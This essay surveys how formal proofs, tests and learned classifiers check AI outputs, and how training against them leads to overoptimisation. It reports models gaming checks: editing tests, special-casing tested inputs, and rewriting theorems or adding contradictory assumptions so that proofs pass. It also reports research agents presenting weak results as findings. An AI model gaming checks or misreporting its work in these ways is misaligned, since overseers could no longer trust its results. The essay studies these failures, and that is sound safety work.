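Claude's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem shows this at scale. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes dozens of Claude agents defining concepts and proving intermediate theorems, then using these to prove harder ones. The agents proved 30,300 theorems in 11 days and used 29,500 of them in the final 13-million-line proof. People had expected the work to take years. But the agents had a human proof to follow, because Andrew Wiles had proved the theorem in the 1990s.

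### From school mathematics to the Riemann hypothesis

Early attempts to check a model's mathematics used learned classifiers. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI collected about 8,500 school-level problems. They used best-of-n with 100 solutions per test problem, scored by a second model trained to predict which were correct. This improved results about as much as making the generator 30 times larger. Beyond about 400 solutions per problem the results got worse, probably because the larger samples included wrong solutions that the verifier scored highly. Later developers relied more on fixed rules. To train its R1 models, released in January 2025, DeepSeek compared final answers with known ones and ran code against tests, partly because it expected a generator to exploit a learned reward model. These checks take little compute,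 but unlike a proof checker, they can't verify the reasoning behind a correct answer.

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Their proof is about 17 million lines of Lean. Hindustan Times reports that the organisation that develops Lean ran the code through its checker the next day and declared "full confidence" in it. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich says in Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026) that he doesn't understand the proof yet but that the computer is "way pickier than I am". Alpöge said that he hadn't mastered much of the surrounding mathematics.

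This is good evidence that a classifier can reliably check the outputs of a generator far more capable than itself, since Lean's kernel is a small program that can't discover proofs. But Lean was available for more than ten years before anyone used it to prove the Riemann hypothesis. The checker made the result trustworthy, but getting a proof to check first required a generator good enough to succeed at least sometimes.

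### Proofs about software

The same method can establish facts about programs. Anthropic and its partner Theorem report in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The work started from fuzz tests, which run a program on many generated inputs to look for crashes. Claude turned these tests into formal statements that no input crashes the program, then wrote the proofs. Rocq, a proof checker similar to Lean, checked them.

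According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the no-crash proofs cover inputs under 64 MB. There are more than 2 to the power of 500 million such inputs, so testing could never cover them all. RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* ("Hidden errors in software") mentions an image decoder bug that appears only with an input of about 64 MB and more than 2 GB of memory.

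For comparison, experts needed 20 person-years to verify seL4, the core of an operating system. But the seL4 team showed that their code does everything its specification says, whereas Claude mostly showed that programs don't crash, and only for single-threaded programs in a simplified model of a computer. A Google DeepMind project is closer to seL4. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* reports that AI agents proved that the compiled encryption code of the messaging app Signal matches its specification. The agents wrote about 5.3 million lines of Lean for this and another 1.2 million for the mathematics of the protocol.

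### Whether the proved property is the one people wanted

A checked proof guarantees that the stated property holds, but that property may not be what anyone wanted. Suppose the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and a proof checker will accept a proof that it does. The specification also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input. A generator rewarded for meeting the incomplete version could learn to write programs that return empty lists, with a valid proof every time.

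Models sometimes introduce such gaps themselves. *Bugs in LLM generated proofs* (Jones, 2026) describes a language model rewriting a theorem as something easier to prove, without showing that the two are equivalent. Adding contradictory assumptions before the theorem has a similar effect, because anything follows from a contradiction. Rute (2025) wrote on a Lean forum that such tricks had been rare so far. Anthropic could compare Claude's statement of Fermat's Last Theorem with the one already in Lean's main mathematical library, but most software has no such reference.

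Wentworth made the strongest version of this objection. He could in principle demand that a contractor writing part of an app formally prove that the code does what he wants and has no security holes. But he expected that formally specifying what he wants would take at least as much work as writing the code, and he often doesn't understand what he wants well enough to specify it. He added that a security expert would be suspicious of the verifier's assumptions.

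The 2026 projects address part of this. For the 123 libraries, the specification came from tests that programmers had already written. Theorem's *lf-lean* describes another shortcut, for translating existing code into Lean. A program derives the specification, which requires the translation to behave like the original. Models translated 97% of 1,276 statements this way without help. People solved six very hard ones in about two person-days, and the models then finished the rest. But a translation that meets this kind of specification also keeps any errors in the original.

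Something new needs a new specification, and people still do much of the work of specifying it. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that most of the human labour on a cryptographic protocol went into the statements and definitions, which people reviewed over dozens of rounds. A full protocol can require someone to audit a thousand lines of Lean. The team still found this much easier than checking every argument in the original paper by hand, so Wentworth's claim that specification takes as much effort as the work itself looks too strong for this case. For Signal, agents drafted the specifications too, and flagged 1% of the codebase for people to review. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), writing for a company that sells verification, say in *The proof is in the spec* that specification and modelling are now the bottleneck because proofs have become so easy to produce.

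An experiment at Anthropic gives some idea of how much a stated property helps in finding bugs. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes 21 known logic bugs, in which software breaks a rule its programmers meant it to follow. Claude Mythos 5 attempted informal proofs of correctness and found 8 of the bugs when it had to work out the rules from the code, and all 21 when the researchers told it the rule. When it reviewed the code without attempting a proof, it found 11 if it wasn't told the rule and 20 if it was. The comparison somewhat overstates the value of specifications, because being told which rule a bug breaks is also a hint about where to look, and someone writing a specification for new software has no such hint.

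Wentworth's worry about assumptions has also turned out to be justified. Ten AI agents wrote a version of zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean and proved it correct. *Who watches the watchers* tests that program and reports two bugs, neither in the code that the proofs covered. One let an attacker make the program unusable, which no specification had ruled out, and the other was a memory error in the software that runs Lean programs. Anthropic gives a similar warning about FlashProve, a prototype for proving which AI model wrote a reply. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that the team won't promise that its paper, Lean proofs and running code all match.

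Many safety properties have no formal statement. Redwood's rule forbids a sentence that introduces an injury "on the most natural reading", and nobody knows how to write that in Lean. A developer can have an exact checker for memory errors, but has to rely on people or a learned classifier to check for injuries.

### Passing the tests without doing the task

Most software has tests instead of proofs. A test runs the program on particular inputs and compares the results with the expected ones, so it checks those inputs exactly and no others. A program can pass three tests by storing the three expected answers, which a proof covering every input would rule out.

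Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini measured how often models take such shortcuts in *ImpossibleBench* (2025). They changed the tests of existing programming problems to contradict the written description. One version slightly altered an expected answer, and another added a second copy of a test with a different expected answer, so that no program could pass both without a shortcut. A model that follows the description must fail, so every pass involves a shortcut. On problems from SWE-bench, a collection of real software repairs, OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the time in the first version and 54% in the second. Models edited the tests, wrote special cases for the tested inputs, or changed what it means for two values to be equal.

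These rates apply to tasks with no honest way to pass, and a model will presumably cheat less when it can solve the problem. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero, but it also removes feedback useful to a programmer. The effect of training depends on the ratio of honest solutions to shortcuts among the attempts that pass. Suppose that 10% of a generator's attempts solve the task, 20% exploit the tests and the other 70% fail. Two thirds of the passing attempts are then shortcuts, and the reward makes them more likely along with the real solutions. This is overoptimisation, even though the checker correctly reported which attempts passed. Shortcuts also tend to work on many problems, so the generator may have more opportunities to practise them.

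### Research, where no program can decide

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on a task that has no checker. They took the research questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 of model use, plus computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would a conference submission. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the reviewers scored their papers 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both. A second run on one of the questions, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had nearly all the same problems.

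The agents proposed ideas much like the authors' own but tested them on small or artificial datasets, then presented weak negative results as findings. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and left more than half of their model budget unspent. By contrast, Kirgis and colleagues cite several projects in which agents beat human experts at improving a fixed score, such as the speed of training a small language model. Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues thought the work was poor enough that any such bias didn't affect the verdict.

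The agents did have a rough equivalent of a classifier, because they were instructed to send drafts to AI reviewers. Across dozens of rounds, those reviewers never recommended acceptance, and they raised many of the problems that human reviewers later found. The agents repeatedly got the right verdict, with reasons, and responded by adding caveats to the findings they already had. In principle, a developer could train a generator on such reviews instead of only showing them to it. But if every draft fails, they all get the same reward and the generator can't learn from it. If the reviewer grades drafts on a scale instead, the generator learns to score well with a learned judge.

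## Training a generator against a learned classifier

A learned classifier can score outputs that no hand-written program can check, such as a short story or an answer to a medical question. A developer can use the score as a reward to train a generator to produce high-scoring outputs by itself. But training rewards an unsafe output that the classifier wrongly accepts as much as a safe output with the same score, so a mistake that the classifier rarely made before training can become common.

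### From a score to a training signal

Training works as it does with proofs and tests, except that the classifier provides the scores. The generator writes a group of outputs for each prompt, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely.

Developers usually also subtract a penalty for moving away from the base generator. Let Q(y) be the probability that the base generator gives output y, and P(y) the probability that the generator in training gives it. The penalty for y is β·ln(P(y)/Q(y)), where β is a number the developer chooses. With β = 0.1, an output that has become 20 times as likely has a penalty of 0.1 × ln 20, or 0.3, so a score of 0.9 is worth only 0.6. The average penalty over the generator's outputs is β times the KL divergence from the base generator. Training therefore maximises

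average score − β·KL(P‖Q)

Nothing more can be gained once every output is worth the same after its penalty, because moving probability from one output to another no longer helps. At that point score(y) − β·ln(P(y)/Q(y)) is the same constant for every y. Solving for P gives the best possible generator:

P*(y) = Q(y)·exp(score(y)/β) / Z

Z is the sum of Q(y)·exp(score(y)/β) over all outputs, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) gives a short proof that no other generator does as well as P*. For any generator P, the quantity that training maximises equals β·(ln Z − KL(P‖P*)), and the KL divergence is zero if P and P* are identical and positive otherwise. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the formula for P* as Bayes' rule, with the base generator as the prior and the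 score as the evidence.

### Training on pass or fail

If the score is 1 when the classifier passes the output and 0 when it doesn't, the formula multiplies the odds of a passing output by exp(1/β). The table shows the share of passing outputs from the best possible generator on an easy prompt and a hard one.

| Penalty weight (β) | Two thirds of base outputs pass | 1 in 1,000 base outputs passes |
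|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 0.3% |
| 0.2 | 99.7% | 13% |
| 0.1 | 99.998% | 96% |

As β approaches zero, P* converges to the distribution that rejection sampling gives, with probability Q(y)/A for each passing output, where A is the acceptance rate. Dymetman calls this distribution the filtered model and proves that, of all generators whose outputs always pass, it is the closest to the base generator in KL divergence. Ideal training on a pass/fail score therefore produces the same distribution as a filter, with the same share of false accepts.

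Without the penalty, training maximises only the average score, and every generator whose outputs all pass gets the maximum of 1. A story generator that repeats one harmless sentence forever ties with the filtered model, and so does one that repeats a single injurious sentence the classifier misses. A chatbot that refuses every request also gets the maximum score, and the Qwen chatbot trained only on its classifier's approval ended up close to doing this. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, that chatbot's scores on mathematics and coding tests hardly changed, so the damage was mostly to how it answered requests like those in its safety training.

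Dymetman argues that training with a small KL penalty can also collapse, because a real model can only approximate the filtered distribution. One of his examples has five possible outputs, three of them valid. One generator produces the valid outputs in nearly the right proportions, but only 93% of its outputs are valid. Another is valid 98% of the time but gives 88% of its probability to a single output. Their KL divergences from the base generator are 0.44 and 1.22 nats, so the second generator scores higher whenever the penalty weight β is below 0.05/0.78, or about 0.064. Lowering β to remove the last few invalid outputs therefore favours the more repetitive generator.

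Researchers have seen this loss of variety in models trained on checkable problems. A single attempt succeeds more often than the base model's, but the chance that at least one of many attempts succeeds can fall below the base model's. For safety, collapse makes the result depend on luck, since the few remaining outputs might include a false accept. A developer can reduce the risk by filtering outputs and training the generator to imitate those that pass, which rewards it for covering all of them instead of the easiest few.

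### How common a rare mistake can become

Suppose that false accepts make up a share e of the filter's outputs, and that training moves the generator k nats from the filtered distribution. The new share of false accepts, z, has an upper limit that follows from dividing the outputs into two groups, false accepts and everything else. A KL divergence equals the divergence between the sizes of the two groups plus terms for changes within each group, which are never negative. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this split for correct and incorrect answers. Dropping the extra terms leaves

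k ≥ z·ln(z/e) + (1 − z)·ln((1 − z)/(1 − e))

The right-hand side is at least z·ln(1/e) − ln 2, because z·ln z + (1 − z)·ln(1 − z) is never below −ln 2. Rearranging gives

z ≤ (k + ln 2) / ln(1/e)

For Redwood's filter, e was about 0.003%, so ln(1/e) is about 10.4. With k = 1, the limit is 1.69/10.4, or 16%. Solving the earlier inequality exactly gives 13%. A generator could reach that by making every false accept about 4,500 times as likely and everything else slightly less likely.

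| Distance from the filtered distribution (k, in nats) | Simple limit on false accepts | Exact limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7.6% | 1.8% |
| 0.5 | 11% | 7.3% |
| 1 | 16% | 13% |
| 2 | 26% | 25% |
| 5 | 55% | 55% |

A better classifier improves this guarantee very slowly, because e appears only inside a logarithm. Even if only one passing output in a trillion were a false accept, the simple limit for k = 1 would still be 6%.

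A generator can make a very rare output far more likely with only a small increase in KL divergence, because KL divergence averages over outputs. Best-of-16 moves at most 1.8 nats from the base generator and makes no output more than 16 times as likely. About 0.002% of the base generator's unfiltered sentences contain injuries that the classifier misses, so best-of-16 can't raise that share above 0.032%. For a trained generator known only to have moved 1.8 nats, the limit is about 23%.

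These limits are worst cases. Training with a pass/fail score and a penalty does not favor false accepts over other passing outputs, but adding a helpfulness score often does, because dangerous instructions can be exactly what the user asked for. For example, Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI use a reward of helpfulness multiplied by safety. If every safe answer earns 0.7 and a full set of dangerous instructions that the safety grader wrongly passes earns 1, the formula for P* multiplies the odds of the dangerous answers by exp(0.3/β). If these answers start at 0.003% of outputs, they reach 0.06% with β = 0.1, 1.2% with β = 0.05, 40% with β = 0.03 and 99% with β = 0.02, even though the grader's error rate on the original outputs stays the same.

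Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) prove a more general result in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*. A generator's regret is how far its true reward falls short of the best generator's. For any fixed error above zero, there are data distributions on which a reward model's average error is no larger than that, but a generator that is optimal for the reward model has high regret. Penalizing the generator for moving away from a starting policy doesn't remove the problem in general.

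The paper also proves that a small enough error does guarantee low regret for a given data distribution, but how small depends on the rarest outputs. If one output makes up a billionth of the data, a reward model can be completely wrong about it and still have an average error of only about a billionth. A language model can produce outputs far rarer than that, so no achievable average error would rule out every serious misjudgment.

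### How overoptimisation looks in experiments

Measuring overoptimisation requires knowing the true quality of many outputs, which would be expensive to get from people. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. This "gold" model compared pairs of answers, and the team trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its judgments. They then optimised GPT-3 models against the proxies, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n, and evaluated the results with the gold model.

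The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the initial generator. The gold score followed d·(a − b·d) for best-of-n and d·(a − b·ln d) for reinforcement learning, where a and b are constants fitted to the data. With best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence at the peak. With reinforcement learning, it returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using samples of up to 1,000 outputs, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

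They explain the two constants by two kinds of error. Random noise in the proxy wastes part of the optimisation, so the gold score rises more slowly than the proxy score. If the variance of the noise is half the variance of true quality, each extra point of proxy score brings two thirds of a point of true quality. Noise of this kind never makes quality fall. They attribute the fall mostly to outputs unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers are better in the training data, the proxy learns to reward length and keeps doing so after extra length stops helping.

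More data and a larger reward model both helped, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger generator gained less from the training, and its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as a smaller generator's. A KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early, because the gold score depended only on how far the generator had moved, though this result may depend on the training settings. The experiment didn't cover a generator that deliberately manipulates its reward model. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this, and warned that a generator that did could break the pattern.

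Another method, direct preference training, adjusts the generator using pairs of better and worse answers, without a separate reward model, but overoptimisation still occurs. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for overoptimisation in reinforcement learning also fits this method, with GPT-4's preferences as the measure of quality.

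Gao and colleagues had no neat formula for how the amount of training data affects the peak. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They treat possible answers as independent draws from a bell curve of quality with standard deviation σ. With a KL budget of K nats and M comparisons, they prove that the average gain in true quality is at most

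σ·√(2·min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

where p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. If p is 0.001 and M is 300,000, the logarithm is 6.4, so a budget beyond 6.4 nats can't raise the limit and leaves more room for overoptimisation. A hundred times as much data would raise that figure to 11 nats and the greatest possible gain by only 31%.

In their experiment, a gold model with 70 billion parameters labelled up to 300,000 pairs of answers, and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters learned from the labels. The team selected from up to 8,192 answers to each test prompt and recorded the highest average gold score. The formula explained 97–99% of the variation in that peak when the labels had no noise, and about 95–96% when the team made a third of the labels disagree with the gold model. A linear relationship with the amount of data fitted far worse. For the smallest proxy,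 a plain logarithm fitted almost as well as its square root, so the evidence for sharply diminishing returns from extra data is stronger than the evidence for the exact formula. Aouad and colleagues reweighted existing answers by the formula for P* instead of training a generator, so the results describe the ideal outcome of training.

Both experiments measure average quality, which a mistake in one answer out of 50,000 would barely change. A gold score can therefore keep rising while a rare and serious harm becomes more common.

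### When a KL penalty gives no protection

The bell curve matters because it makes scores far above average extremely rare. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that if a reward model's errors have a heavy tail, a generator can earn an arbitrarily high average reward with no gain in true quality, while staying arbitrarily close to the base generator in KL divergence. A heavy tail means that the chance of an error above t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows.

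For example, suppose the chance of an error above t is 1/t². At t = 1,000,000 that is one in a trillion. Training could raise it to one in 100,000, which would add at least 10 to the average reward while increasing the KL divergence by only 0.00015 nats. If the chance were exp(−t), adding 10 this way would require about 10 nats, however large t was. Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are light-tailed like this and unrelated to true quality, weakening the KL penalty improves true quality without limit. They doubt that errors are unrelated to quality in practice.

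They tested two open reward models and found scores consistent with light tails. They also searched for inputs with unusually high scores. The best one they found was so improbable that a generator would have to move about 13 nats to use it in 1% of its outputs, which would raise its average reward by less than 0.03.

A score between 0 and 1 can't have a heavy tail, so a classifier's probability is safer than an unbounded reward in this respect. But the earlier limit on false accepts doesn't depend on large scores. A classifier can still give a dangerous answer a score of 1, and a generator within 1 nat of the filtered distribution can produce such answers 13% of the time.

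### Steering away from the boundary

Training can also weaken a filter that stays in place. If a developer rewards the generator for getting past the filter, an output just under the threshold earns the same reward as one far below it. With a threshold of 0.5, a small edit might lower an answer's estimated chance of being unsafe from 0.6 to 0.49, which is enough to pass. Lowering it to 0.02 would usually mean changing the answer much more and removing more of what the user asked for. Many outputs therefore end up close to the threshold, where the filter's decisions are least reliable.

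Ball and Haupt use a simple model to show why this is a problem. In the model, t is the classifier's estimate of the chance that an answer is unsafe, and the estimate is assumed to be accurate. An answer that the user sees is worth u − t, its usefulness minus the expected harm. A blocked answer is worth −λ(1 − t), because blocking is a loss only if the answer was safe. With u = 1, λ = 1 and a threshold of 0.5, the value is 0.98 at t = 0.02, 0.51 at t = 0.49, −0.49 at t = 0.51 and −0.02 at t = 0.98. The value is lowest just above the threshold, so both obviously safe and obviously unsafe answers are better than ones just above it.

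Ball and Haupt's method, Boundary Guidance, trains the generator to avoid outputs that score near the classifier's threshold. The simplest reward is |t − 0.5|, the distance from the threshold. The main version adds a helpfulness score from a separate reward model. They trained four chatbots on 7,880 prompts: 4,000 jailbreaks (prompts written to get around safety training), 3,000 ordinary requests and 880 harmful questions. The classifier was Meta's Llama Guard 2, and training included a KL penalty.

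They then tested each chatbot on 1,000 new prompts with the filter running. GPT-4.1 rated helpfulness from 1 to 4 and harmfulness from 0 to 3.

| Chatbot | Helpfulness before | Helpfulness after | Harmfulness before | Harmfulness after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 2.13 | 2.26 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 2.72 | 2.75 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 2.63 | 2.66 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
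| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 2.77 | 2.71 | 0.14 | 0.03 |

Harmfulness fell in every case. Helpfulness showed a statistically significant rise for the smallest Qwen model and for Gemma, but the changes for the other two could be due to chance. On directly harmful questions, the three larger chatbots became less helpful.

With |t − 0.5| as the only reward, the three larger chatbots became less harmful and stayed about as helpful. The smallest chatbot's helpfulness fell from 2.13 to 1.40 because it refused almost everything, including ordinary requests. The larger chatbots may have avoided the Qwen3Guard chatbot's collapse because much of their training was on ordinary requests, where a KL penalty favours the base generator's normal answers.

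Other checks weaken the result. Ball and Haupt trained the same chatbots on the helpfulness score alone, without the classifier, and harmfulness fell to 0.15, 0.03, 0.11 and 0.05. Only Gemma did clearly better with Boundary Guidance, and the smallest Qwen model did slightly worse. When Gemini 2.5 Flash replaced GPT-4.1 as the judge of the classifier-only version, harmfulness still fell, but only the largest chatbot kept its helpfulness. Each result comes from a single training run. A different reinforcement learning algorithm, tried on one chatbot, produced no significant change.

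The reward is also a problem if the generator itself needs to be safe. Under |t − 0.5|, an answer that is 98% likely to be unsafe earns exactly as much as one that is 2% likely. The 2025 version of the paper prints the main reward as helpfulness plus t when t is above 0.5 and helpfulness minus t when it is below. Of two equally helpful answers, the obviously unsafe one would then earn a full point more. Rewarding obviously unsafe answers makes sense when a filter will catch them, but anyone who downloaded the generator and ran it without the filter would see them.

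Since the tests kept the filter on, lower harmfulness could mean that the chatbots wrote safer answers or that the filter caught more of their unsafe ones. In a variant of the method, Ball and Haupt aimed for the second result by rewarding more obviously unsafe answers to prompts that a classifier judged unsafe. The number of blocked answers rose from 33 to 305 for the largest chatbot and from 88 to 360 for the 7-billion-parameter one. The filter still missed some unsafe answers, and harmfulness rose for three of the four chatbots. The largest, for example, gave a user tips for cheating on a mathematics exam.

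Ball and Haupt also acknowledge that if the classifier is confidently wrong about some kind of harm, the method may produce more of it, since a confident mistake is as far from the decision boundary as a confident correct classification.

### Grading the answer rather than the request

OpenAI's safe-completions training, used for GPT-5, aims to make the generator safe without a filter by giving no reward to clearly unsafe answers. It replaced an approach that trained models to refuse or comply depending on the request. Yuan and colleagues show the weakness of that approach with two requests for the same information about setting off a pyrotechnic charge. OpenAI's earlier model o3 refused the one that sounded malicious and answered the neutral one in full.

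Under the new method, a grader scores safety by comparing the answer with a written policy. A severe violation gets 0, and a borderline one gets a score between 0 and 1. The helpfulness score also counts indirect help, such as a safe alternative or a clear explanation of a refusal, so a generator can score fairly well on a dangerous request without giving dangerous details.

The mixed reward in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* uses fixed penalties instead. An unsafe answer gets at most −10, a refusal at most −5, and any other answer its helpfulness score. A refusal therefore scores clearly higher than an unsafe answer, whereas multiplication gives a curt refusal almost as little reward as a dangerous answer. But the mixed reward gives a slightly unsafe answer much the same score as a very dangerous one.

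Yuan and colleagues compared two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training. They used about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT and had a reasoning model grade the answers. The safe-completions version was safer on requests with an unclear purpose and about equally safe on the rest. On malicious requests, its safe answers scored more than a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. GPT-5's reasoning model was also safer than o3, by 9 percentage points on unclear requests and 10 on malicious ones, although the two models differ in many other ways.

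The remaining failures were also less serious. On 620 prompts related to biological weapons, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers posed a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. One would expect this from a reward that depends on severity, but it may also reflect the pull towards the boundary that Ball and Haupt describe. If more detail makes an answer more helpful, the answer with the highest reward is the most detailed one that the grader still rates as safe, so a slight grading error produces a slightly unsafe answer. In the controlled comparison, the safe-completions model did a little worse on malicious requests for help with wrongdoing, but the researchers think these extra failures were mostly mild.

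A grader that applies the same policy as the training reward could share its mistakes, so the human evaluation is stronger evidence. Three to five outside reviewers, who had not seen OpenAI's policy, judged the answers to each of 2,000 prompts. They rated 90% of the safe-completions model's answers safe, compared with 87% for the version trained to refuse. They found the safe-completions model's answer more helpful 53% of the time, and the other version's more helpful 30% of the time. They also rated 90% of GPT-5's answers safe, compared with 85% of o3's. About one in ten of GPT-5's answers to these prompts still seemed unsafe or borderline unsafe to the reviewers, so a filter would still be useful.

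## How strong the classifier must be compared with the generator

Best-of-n and training both favour outputs that the classifier scores well, so they tend to select outputs that it wrongly scores as safe. A classifier is robust if it stays correct on outputs chosen because they score well. Accuracy on ordinary outputs doesn't guarantee robustness. Suppose a classifier is wrong about only one of a million possible outputs but gives that output the best score. It is 99.9999% accurate, but a long enough search for the best score will find that output.

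### Climbing the score of an image classifier

An image classifier gives a probability to each label on a list, such as "lion" or "starfish". Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, started with random images, repeatedly altered them at random and kept the versions that made a classifier more confident in some label. Fewer than 50 rounds produced images that a classifier for handwritten digits labelled as digits with 99.99% confidence, although they looked nothing like digits. A classifier trained on 1.3 million photographs was harder to fool, but it still gave 45 of its 1,000 labels to unrecognisable images with at least 99% confidence.

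The team also tried to fix the digit classifier by adding the fooling images to its training set under a new label and retraining it. The new classifier learned to recognise those images, but another search found new ones that fooled it, even after many rounds of retraining.

Robust training is a different approach. Ordinary training reduces a classifier's average loss L(x, y), a measure of its error on image x with correct label y. Robust training reduces the average of

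max L(x + δ, y), over all small changes δ

so the classifier has to be right about the worst small alteration of each image. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, used a classifier trained this way to generate images. For each label, they drew a random starting image from a bell curve fitted to real photographs with that label. They then altered the pixels step by step to raise the classifier's score for the label, staying within a set distance of the starting image. The results were varied, recognisable pictures.

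Their classifier was far better at producing images than the photograph classifier in the 2014 experiment, although it was only 45% accurate, compared with about 57%. Searching for images that it scored highly led to real features of the label instead of noise.

Santurkar and colleagues' images scored 259 on the Inception Score, a standard measure of image quality, compared with 233 for BigGAN, a leading image generator at the time. But BigGAN did much better on a measure that compares generated images with real ones, scoring 7.4 to their 36.0, where lower is better. They attribute their high Inception Score to the fact that it depends on how confident another classifier's predictions are, and images that raise one classifier's confidence often raise another's. A developer who trains a generator on one safety classifier and tests it with a similar one could overestimate the generator's safety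 for the same reason.

Later researchers used robust classifiers to steer diffusion models, which turn noise into a picture in many small steps. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) reports better images with a robust classifier than with an ordinary one. A generator that learns from a classifier's score follows the directions in which that score rises. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026), which also uses robust training, explains that in an ordinary classifier these directions can be changed arbitrarily without affecting its accuracy.

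Restricting the search for outputs can partly make up for a classifier's lack of robustness. In *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, Fort and Whitaker (2025) used ordinary, non-robust versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with descriptions. Adjusting pixels directly to fit a description produced images that looked like noise. When they instead built each image as a sum of layers, from a single pixel up to 224 by 224, and adjusted all the layers at once while randomly shifting the image and adding noise, they got recognisable volcanoes and winter streets. A KL penalty restricts the search in a similar way when a developer trains a text generator.

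Even the most robust classifiers accept many images that people wouldn't. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) studied all the images, each made up of 3,072 numbers, that a classifier assigns to a label with more than 90% confidence. For an ordinary classifier, these images vary in about 3,060 independent directions, while real photographs with the same label vary in only about 10. Almost any image is therefore close to one that the classifier would confidently call a cat. For the most robust classifiers, the accepted images still varied in about 250 directions. Random samples of them looked like noise for most labels, though a few showed recognisable horses, dogs and deer.

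Robustness to small alterations also doesn't guarantee agreement with people. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), Reznik, Sipper and colleagues made 1,008 images on which two robust classifiers confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each classifier agreed with people about half the time, but the average had to be 50%, because whenever one classifier in a pair matched a person's choice, the other didn't. A fairer test used 17 other robust classifiers that had no part in making the images. They agreed with individual people 67% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81% of the time.

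### When both start from the same model

Redwood's researchers considered training a generator to write injurious sentences that their classifier would miss, but decided it wasn't promising enough to try. They reasoned that if the generator and the classifier start from the same base model, they know roughly the same things. If the generator can learn to produce some set of injurious sentences reliably, a classifier with equivalent training data should have been able to learn that those sentences are injurious, and so catch them.

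If this is right, a classifier only has to be about as capable as the generator. Redwood's own experiment didn't meet this condition, because its classifier was a separate model about a ninth of the generator's size.

*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) comes close to a direct test, although its reward models judged the general quality of answers, not safety. In the controlled version, the attacking generator and the reward models all started from the same 8-billion-parameter language model. The attacker earned a high reward for answers that the target reward model scored above its average for the prompt but a second reward model scored low. Scores from a larger reward model, with 70 billion parameters, served as the ground truth. On all 128 test prompts, the attacker found an answer that the target rated above average and the larger model rated far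 below average.

The generator reliably produced bad outputs that the target classifier missed. The attack worked by finding answers on which the target disagreed with a second reward model, trained on the same data in a different random order. The base model and data were therefore good enough to produce a scorer that rejected these answers, but the target happened to learn something else. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) describes this as a general problem, in which reward models trained on the same data behave very differently on unfamiliar inputs.

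The result depended on a deliberate attack. When the researchers instead trained a generator on the target's score for three times as long as was useful, it produced such answers on only about 1% of test prompts. Its answers were odd in some ways, such as having too much formatting, but were often still good.

Redwood's condition of equivalent training data is hard to meet during ordinary training. The generator learns a lot about the classifier because it gets a score for every output it tries, but a fixed classifier learns nothing about the generator. Bukharin and colleagues corrected this by retraining the reward model with about 1,000 of the attacker's answers added to its data, labelled as worse than ordinary answers. After two rounds, their attack no longer worked. This supports a weaker version of Redwood's argument, that a classifier of equal ability can learn to catch the generator's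 bad outputs once it has been trained on enough of them.

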